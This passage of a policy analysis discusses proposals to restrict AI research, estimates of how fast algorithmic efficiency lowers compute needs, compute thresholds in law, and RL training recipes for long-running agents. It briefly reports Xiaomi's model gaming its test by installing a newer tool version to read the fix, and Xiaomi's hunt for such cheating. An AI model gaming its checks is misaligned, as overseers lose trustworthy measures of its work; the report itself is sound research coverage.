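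*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting compute. Scher and colleagues argue that such a limit fails if methods keep improving, and a calculation from their figures shows how quickly. An illegal run of 10^24 operations on 16 unmonitored H100s would take about two years at full rated speed. But they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could perform that run in about a week without needing approval.

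Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They worry that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. Without limits on research, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

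### What the draft restricts and exempts

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required
- methods of training across scattered sites that would make it possible to escape monitoring or evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
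- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

Under the draft, research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could keep using existing AI models, and inspectors would check how the larger clusters of chips were being used. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission, although a small run could still break the research rules.

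The draft's treatment of elicitation is less clear. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, but its commentary says the ban would have to cover advances in inference as well as training. A better harness for an existing open-weight model might or might not be banned. This matters because existing models would remain in circulation.

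### How inspectors would check

Chip monitoring would catch large training runs, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that many innovations need less than the equivalent of eight H100s. The draft lets anyone own twice that much unmonitored, so Scher and colleagues rely mainly on watching people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

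As another check, medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in one would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The plan is more feasible if it has to cover fewer people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A government could track even the tens of thousands of people in Scher's later estimate, but it would need a large and intrusive agency.

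Inspections of suspicious sites require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other, which Scher and colleagues expect both to do anyway.

### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that the draft would criminalise ordinary science, since a professor could break the law by teaching a better training algorithm. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that AI improves through both compute and methods, so a halt that limits only one of them will fail. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Anyone who doubts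 that superintelligence is near or likely to be catastrophic will think this far out of proportion to the risk, and will find little in the draft to persuade them otherwise.

They also point to precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt such rules, not that the rules would work for AI.

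Defining what to restrict is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need narrowing to leave out spellcheckers. Separating general from specific research is harder still, because a method invented for drug discovery may also improve chatbots. The wording on efficiency has the same gap as the review board. It covers methods that "dramatically" reduce compute, so five methods that each cut compute by a quarter might all escape it, although the commentary describes a ban on anything that makes AI more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to the Research Controls division, which could revise the categories as the science changed. That makes the rules adaptable, but a researcher could start a legal project and find it banned halfway through.

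They concede that enforcement could miss a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on common hardware. They expect most scientists to obey the law and think legal restrictions would badly hamper the rest. If a country openly defied the agreement, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. They also say monitoring will become harder if governments wait. Their plan relies on their August 2025 judgement that existing models couldn't do much AI research themselves. Once models can, inspectors would have to monitor the models' work as well as people's.

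Critics may also fear that a state with the power to track researchers and inspect computers would abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if somebody could control such a system, and elsewhere they argue that nobody yet knows how. Verification might also leak sensitive information, as they acknowledge, because an auditor who recognises a forbidden method has also learned it.

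They wrote in 2025 that the political will for an agreement did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency measures. Politicians have since taken up the broader idea of a ban. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead an international effort. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (September 2026), Perrigo reported on bills in Britain and the United States. Alex Sobel MP introduced the British bill, which would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to champion an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, dismisses the AI companies' calls to pace development as inadequate and wants to prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues.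 A legislature that passed such a ban could easily tell a superintelligence from a medical scanner, but it would still have to say which training methods researchers may work on.

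## How far efficiency gains bring dangerous models within reach of small budgets

The urgency of all these proposals depends on how fast better methods make dangerous models affordable. A company that keeps one good method secret may hold back poorer imitators for years if the compute needed for a given capability falls slowly, but only for months if it falls quickly. Published estimates of this decline range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

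### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat AI training as two conversions. A developer turns money into computing operations by paying for chips, then turns operations into performance by training a model. If i is the sum invested, f_h the conversion that hardware provides and f_a the conversion that training methods provide, then performance is

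p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is a task that this performance lets the model do, such as writing working code. Capabilities can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly.

Both conversions improve with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, and that each operation becomes about three times as effective. A developer that spends the same sum every year therefore gets a better model each time, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If performance rises steadily with spending, a smaller budget can also match last year's performance. This is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000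 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell nearly fourfold a year.

The model also explains why the biggest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and that the cost falls sixfold a year. A leader with $1 billion reaches it now, a company with $50 million in about 1.7 years, and a group with $100,000 in about 5.1 years. The leader's larger budget is enough to put it first, even if its methods are no better. By the time the company reaches the capability, the leader's unchanged budget buys what would have cost $20 billion at the start.

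This order of arrival creates the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. Pilz and colleagues caution that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is in wide use. They also note that narrow tools are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous even if it was never expensive to train.

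The leader's better model does not always protect everyone else, either. It might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that people can use only the models they train themselves. All three assumptions fail in practice. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their advantage. Algorithmic secrets give them a better f_a than outsiders have. Anyone can use a published model without paying to train it, which matters a great deal for small groups.

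### Three ways to measure the rate

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The paper fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only gains in pre-training. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of roughly 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which collects such estimates.

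The statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which excludes any advantage from secret methods. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls this assumption clearly false. It also reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

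Measuring progress over many years is difficult because models soon get nearly every question on a test right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. They inferred each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from 1,324 scores, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they treated capability as

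C = k log F + q

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that differ in size but have similar methods, and credited the remaining gains to q. Their main result was a sixfold fall in required compute each year, with a range of 2 to 50. If their value of k is too low, the calculation gives compute too little credit and better methods too much.

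MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets a much higher figure. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to those models gives the annual fall in compute. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

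*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, lower than the figure in its title, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. It also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on the tests, which works out at about a 40-fold gain a year.

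Some of the lines are based on very few models, and their slopes range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the post argued that this spread made the method unreliable, and that newer models may do better on benchmarks partly because their developers trained them for those tests. Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, which a measure of training compute doesn't include. Still, the same commenter used the post's data and expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is closer to MIRI's median than to the older estimate.

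| Work | Annual fall in compute needed | Stated range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 2x to 50x | Mostly pre-training, with some gains from post-training |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | The essay's best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x | Catch-up to a score that some model has already reached |

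Part of the gap arises because MIRI is describing "catch-up", which is how fast others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help a leader do something new. Catching up can be easier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of a model that has reached it. The catch-up rate is more relevant to proliferation.

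Other evidence favours the lower end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test fell 3.2-fold per year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold per year. This estimate excludes the advantages of particular developers, so it leaves out much of what a secret would contribute.

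Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, give a stronger reason for caution. They estimated the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked the estimate against later models. The error was below 2% on four of six benchmarks, but mathematical reasoning kept improving. If the best attainable score for a given amount of compute barely rises, developers still need almost as much compute as before to reach it. Efficiency gains may therefore be much faster for some skills than for others.

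None of these estimates measures a dangerous capability directly, so they don't show how fast the compute needed for expert help with a pathogen is falling. If such help depends mostly on broad scientific knowledge, progress might be closer to the slower benchmarks. Hacking might improve more like mathematics, because a program can check whether an attempt worked. These are guesses, but they are a good reason not to apply one rate to every danger. A range from threefold to twentyfold seems sensible for planning, with sixtyfold as a bad case.

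### Gains that come from data

A good part of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The Epoch AI essay points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. The essay attributes much of the gain to better data, including synthetic data and the outputs of stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

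That 3% excludes the compute that went into the teacher, so somebody still has to pay for the first model.

The estimate that developers differ in efficiency by up to 61-fold needs similar care. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* lists high-quality datasets, teacher models and good engineering as possible causes, along with methods. It estimates that Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. The Epoch AI essay also cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can achieve. Models from the same company varied too. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Since a company's methods don't usually change that much from one model to the next, the 61-fold figure is better read as an upper limit on what a secret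 is worth than as a typical value.

### Whether small developers gain as much

A developer with little compute may also gain less from a good method than one with a lot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found over 2012–2023. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed.

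Most components gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and a few other innovations brought the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by training models of different sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced in language modelling. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If the trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early transformer improved efficiency about 350-fold, and all the innovations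 together improved it about 3,360-fold. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the total gain over the decade might have been 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of such a case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100. The capability of a laboratory with T = 1,000 rises from 10,000 to 100,000. A small developer with T = 10 stays at 100, because it has too little compute to benefit from the better algorithms. If real methods behaved like this, a thief with a few chips would gain nothing from a secret that was very useful to a state-backed laboratory.

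Real methods aren't that extreme. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the components they tested helped about equally at every size they tried. Nearly all the scale dependence came from two changes: the move to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The experiments were small, with no model above 29 million parameters, and they left out post-training. According to the Epoch AI essay, the results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach modern budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for scale dependence in data on published models and found it negligible, although controlled experiments are better suited to detecting it.

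The pattern also might not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. If compute became scarce, researchers might look harder for methods that help small runs.

Small models already take much less compute to train than they once did. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that, among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on a general knowledge test, after adjusting for guesswork, fell 50-fold to about 10^21.4 operations. Sixteen H100 chips at full rated speed could do that in less than two days. A model with that score is no great threat, but the drop in compute shows that better methods and data can greatly help small training runs.

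The two findings are compatible if better architectures help large training runs most, while better data and distillation help small ones. In that case, a secret architecture matters mainly to rivals with big clusters, while a company with a few hundred chips could gain more from a method for producing excellent training data.

Scale dependence may also make some secrets last longer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that excels only in large runs is hard to find without a large cluster, so developers who lack the compute to benefit from it are also the least likely to discover it.

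### How long a secret delays outsiders

None of these works calculates how long keeping a secret delays outsiders, but a little algebra gives a rough estimate. The results below are meant as illustrations rather than findings.

Suppose that a capability needs an amount of compute R, that an outsider can afford B, and that the outsider's methods improve g-fold a year. The outsider reaches the capability after ln(R/B) / ln g years. Now suppose that a secret would cut the requirement by a factor of h. With it, the outsider would need only ln(R/(hB)) / ln g years. The difference is the delay:

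delay = ln h / ln g

R and B cancel out, so the delay is the same for a company that can almost afford the capability and a group that is far from affording it, as long as neither could afford it immediately if it had the secret.

| Outsiders' own annual progress (g) | Delay from a 3x secret | Delay from a 10x secret | Delay from a 61x secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
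| 6x | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 20x | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 60x | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |

The table assumes that nobody leaks or rediscovers the secret, that it gives the same efficiency gain at the outsider's scale as at the leader's, and that budgets and chip prices don't change. Relaxing these assumptions mostly shortens the delay. If outsiders' methods improve threefold a year, a secret that gives a tenfold gain delays them by 2.1 years. The delay falls to 1.7 years if chips also give 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, and to 1.1 years if outsiders double their budgets every year as well.

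Secrecy can delay small developers even less when an efficiency gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 budgets, but 7.9 times as efficient for the easier target in their small experiments. If its inventors had kept the transformer secret, and outsiders had improved their efficiency threefold a year without it, a large rival would have been delayed by about four years and a very small one by about two.

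Rediscovery can remove the delay entirely. A company might need two years to reach a capability even if it had the secret today. If it finds the method itself after one year, it still arrives on time, because it didn't need the full saving until the end. Keeping a single method secret therefore delays outsiders most when they are already close to a capability, and less when they are years away and have time to find the method themselves.

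A leader that keeps all its methods secret, year after year, might slow outsiders' rate of progress. If their efficiency gains fall from threefold to twofold a year, a hundredfold reduction in required compute takes 6.6 years instead of 4.2. A ten-thousandfold reduction takes 13.3 years instead of 8.4, so in this case the delay grows with the reduction an outsider needs. The delay is much shorter if progress is already fast. Slowing gains from twentyfold to tenfold a year adds less than six months to a hundredfold reduction.

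Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows outsiders, and the assumed fall from three to two is only an example. But leading developers had already stopped publishing most of their methods by the period MIRI studied. As Pilz and colleagues note, OpenAI revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training in 2023. The estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold therefore describe rapid catch-up despite widespread commercial secrecy, though without the tight security that RAND's higher levels would require. Tighter security might slow catch-up, but it couldn't affect the part that comes from published research or from training on other models' outputs.

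### Who has to train a model at all

These calculations apply to people who train their own models, but a small group can wait for someone else to publish one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) observes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A leaked training secret can shorten a criminal group's wait by helping an open-weight developer release a model sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a capability costs $500 million to reach, the developer has $100 million, the group has $100,000, and better methods cut the cost sixfold each year. The group would have to wait almost five years before it could train such a model itself. The developer would have to wait about 11 months, and the group would have the capability once the developer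 published the weights. If a secret that cuts the cost tenfold leaked to the developer, it could train the model immediately for $50 million. Keeping the secret would therefore delay the group by about 11 months, even though the group could never have used the secret itself.

How long small groups are delayed therefore usually depends on how long the best-funded developer willing to release its model weights is delayed. That delay disappears if the developer raises another $400 million, but small groups wait much longer if it decides not to release the weights.

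Secrecy more directly constrains mid-sized companies and states that are short of chips. They could use a stolen method but can't easily make up for lacking it with more compute, whereas a state with large clusters often can.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports this view of the richest developers. It attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold among the top models it studied, far more than any developer's efficiency advantage. The study concludes that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

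But its data end in March 2025, and it relies mainly on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The Epoch AI essay observes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data as the main reason. If methods and data now account for more of frontier progress, secrets may matter more to well-equipped states than the 80 to 90% figure implies.

### Legal thresholds that lose their meaning

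Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas capabilities become clear only afterwards.

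A fixed number of operations produces more capability every year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, it will need less than the European threshold of 10^25 in about 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, 1.3 years at sixfold or 0.8 years at twentyfold. These times come from the delay formula, with the gap between the capability and the threshold in place of the value of a secret. After that, a developer could train a model with that capability without crossing the threshold, so an unchanged threshold would no longer identify the same danger.

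Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers can last longer, because they keep using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and says the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. The leaders are therefore likely to stay above a fixed threshold, and regulators may want to raise it as less advanced developers cross it too. By contrast, a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability needs to come down as efficiency gains reduce the compute required to reach that capability.

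Lowering the threshold gets harder with each step. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by a factor of 216 over three years, from 10^25 to below 10^23, to keep covering the same capability. Many more developers would fall under the law, most of them with harmless models. Some laws might rely on direct tests of capability instead, but a regulator can test only the models it knows about.

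MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research partly for this reason. Barnett, who examines a regime based on that draft, considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

Without research controls, how long the draft's compute limits would last depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. At the threefold yearly gain the draft assumed, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from the prohibited range to the unregulated one in a little over four years. At MIRI's later estimate of twentyfold, it would take about a year and a half.

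Extra computation at run time raises a model's performance after a legal training run, so it can get around a threshold on training compute even if training becomes no more efficient. Barnett notes that doing this at large scale might still need clusters that governments already monitor.

A secret method keeps compute thresholds useful for longer for outsiders, who still need more compute to get the same result. But it makes the thresholds misleading for the developer that holds the secret. If the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, that developer can use just under 10^25 operations to match anyone else's run of nearly 10^26, and the European presumption would not apply to its model.

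In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. One H100, which is more powerful than a consumer chip, can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year at full rated speed. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would be within that chip's yearly capacity in about seven years. If it fell twentyfold each year, this would take under three years. These extrapolations are the least reliable of all, because they assume that methods developed on huge clusters would work just as well on one chip. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale dependence, the last part of the fall could take much longer than the first.

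## Whether training recipes for long-running agents can be kept secret

Cheaper training lowers the price of a capable model, but a model that answers questions well may still fail at a job that takes hours. Developers train models for such jobs largely with reinforcement learning (RL). The leading American companies keep most of the details secret, but several Chinese companies now publish long accounts of their methods, and the electronics company Xiaomi has also released some of its practice tasks and training software.

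### What the recipe contains

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training process in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. An agent first needs a task environment to practise in. This is a sealed imitation of a workplace that the developer can reset after every attempt, such as a code repository with a bug in it or an office with documents, databases and mock software. Xiaomi built coding tasks from public code changes, its employees' own requests and the source code of existing programs. For office tasks, one AI agent planned the scenario, others filled in the files, and another checked that names, figures and dates agreed.

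Each task also needs an automatic check of success. For code, this is usually a set of tests that the finished program must pass, but tests can reject good solutions and accept bad ones. To find faulty tests, Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times and a second agent compare the solutions with the test results. Where a reference solution existed, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to look for unstable results. For work that no test can judge, such as a business report, another model grades the result against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

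The model will exploit any weakness in the check. When Xiaomi asked its model to fix a bug in an old version of a programming tool, the model installed a newer version and read the fix there. Xiaomi removed leaks like this one, then used a "hack agent" to look for more, and repeated this until the agent found no way to cheat in any environment. In the final training runs, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

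Xiaomi then had its model make 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks in every training step, or about 25,000 attempts per step. The attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Average running times differed by up to 66-fold between sources of tasks, so waiting for the slowest attempts would have left expensive chips idle. Xiaomi's system instead pauses unfinished attempts, updates the model and then resumes them.

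Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions deserve the reward. An attempt may contain hundreds of actions but end in a single pass or fail. Xiaomi uses a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt i gets an advantage

A_i = R_i − R̄

where R_i is its reward and R̄ is the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training makes the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, and developers need harder ones as it improves.

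This method also rewards any mistakes made in a passing attempt. For many coding tasks, Xiaomi therefore has a grader model rank the passing attempts, then multiplies each one's advantage A_i by λ f_i, where f_i is a quality score of at most 1 and λ keeps the total advantage the same. If two of the four passes score 1 and two score 0.5, λ is 4/3, and their advantages become 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. In one of Xiaomi's experiments without this grading, attempts kept getting longer and the pass rate became hard to improve.

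Training can also break down for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Xiaomi's models contain hundreds of sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In one run, the share of nearly idle experts in the layer that Xiaomi tracked rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. When engineers restored the router's original weights, the work was spread more evenly across experts again, so they concluded that changes to the router had caused the problem. They then stopped training the router, which solved it.

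Finally, the recipe has to cover context and tools. A long job produces more text than a model can easily keep track of, so the harness may have to summarise earlier work or split the job among helpers. A model trained in only one harness may learn habits that fail in others. Xiaomi trained a model in four simple harnesses and tested it in three others, where its average success rate on software tasks rose from about 50% to 66%.

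### Ideas, equipment and skill

The algorithms are the easiest part of the recipe to leak. GRPO's central idea fits on one line, and being told "don't train the router" could save a competitor weeks of failed training. Amodei's description of valuable secrets that are only a few lines of code fits this part well.

The environments are much larger. Xiaomi used about 120,000 of them to train an earlier coding agent, according to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes running millions of sandboxes (isolated spaces in which agents can run programs) at once. DeepSeek wrote its own software to schedule them and fitted more than 2,500 onto each machine. A thief with enough access could copy the files but would still need the machines to run the environments.

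DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithm for V4.1-Flash, and credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. This is the company's own judgement, and it had also changed the model's architecture and pre-training data. But if it is right, a rival who stole only DeepSeek's post-training algorithm would have gained almost nothing.

Much of the remaining know-how is practical skill. During training, Xiaomi's engineers monitored how varied the model's outputs were and adjusted the limits on each update to keep that variety within a normal range. They also had to diagnose memory faults, a grader that lost its network connection, and a scheduler whose estimates of task length were wrong because short tasks finished first. A written account of these failures helps, but someone who has dealt with them will probably recognise the next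 one sooner. Companies can therefore lose this skill when staff leave, even if those staff take no files.

### Why the recipe bears on safety

Small gains in reliability have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and RL can also teach them to do this. The same improvement helps an agent finish a software project, a series of machine-learning experiments or an attack on a company's network.

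Cyberattack is also unusually easy for agents to practise. In Xiaomi's security tasks, which made up 4% of its RL training, the agent gets a program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. A simple rule checks that the program crashed in the right way and place. A public collection supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, far more than is available for other security tasks. Xiaomi describes the skill as a foundation for developing working attacks, though defenders also need it to confirm that a flaw is real. AI research also allows many automatic checks, such as whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate. Laboratory biology allows far fewer, so an RL recipe for agents probably adds less to the danger there.

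The case for guarding a recipe is weaker if RL only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. An attacker with an ordinary open-weight model could then make up for the missing recipe by trying repeatedly. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this by giving models more and more attempts at each task, before and after RL. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, across three training algorithms and several kinds of model. RL therefore seems to add something that repeated attempts can't easily replace. This may not hold for the largest agents, because the models it names were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one of the tasks was a simple grid game. But even if RL only made agents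 more consistent, that would still be dangerous, because each failed break-in gives a defender a chance to notice.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented test of whether an RL recipe can stay secret began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used large-scale RL to teach the model to work through a chain of thought before answering, and published charts showing that performance improved with more RL and with more compute spent on each answer. It did not disclose the training tasks, the reward design, the algorithm or the amount of compute. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

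DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 preview. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the two models the paper describes, by applying RL directly to its V3 base model without showing it any worked examples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used GRPO with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek hadn't given it examples of either. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

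R1 was the more polished model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It applied RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on them along with material on writing and other subjects.
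4. It applied RL again to make the model more helpful and less harmful while further improving its reasoning.

DeepSeek also reported that rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps had not worked well for it. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods, so the report saved other laboratories some expensive experiments. But DeepSeek did not release its full training data or its training code.

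There is good evidence that DeepSeek worked out much of the method itself. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. R1-Zero's rewards came from checking answers, so DeepSeek did not need another company's reasoning to produce them. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, described its own RL training for reasoning in the same month as R1, which suggests that several capable teams could have arrived at the idea.

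Other models' outputs may still have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, but did not publish that evidence. In the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. V3 might therefore have learned from those models indirectly, though DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such material. Outsiders can't inspect the full training data to check this. But ordinary chatbot answers collected from the web would be a poor substitute for the reasoning that OpenAI had hidden.

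DeepSeek most likely developed its own method, helped somewhat by knowing that OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI kept its recipe secret, but rivals soon had one that worked about as well. However, the 130-day gap can't be used as a general estimate of how long such a lead lasts. DeepSeek had begun relevant work before o1 came out, and R1 learned mostly from problems with answers that a program could check immediately. Training an agent that works for hours also requires environments, which take longer to build.

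### Learning which methods work at scale

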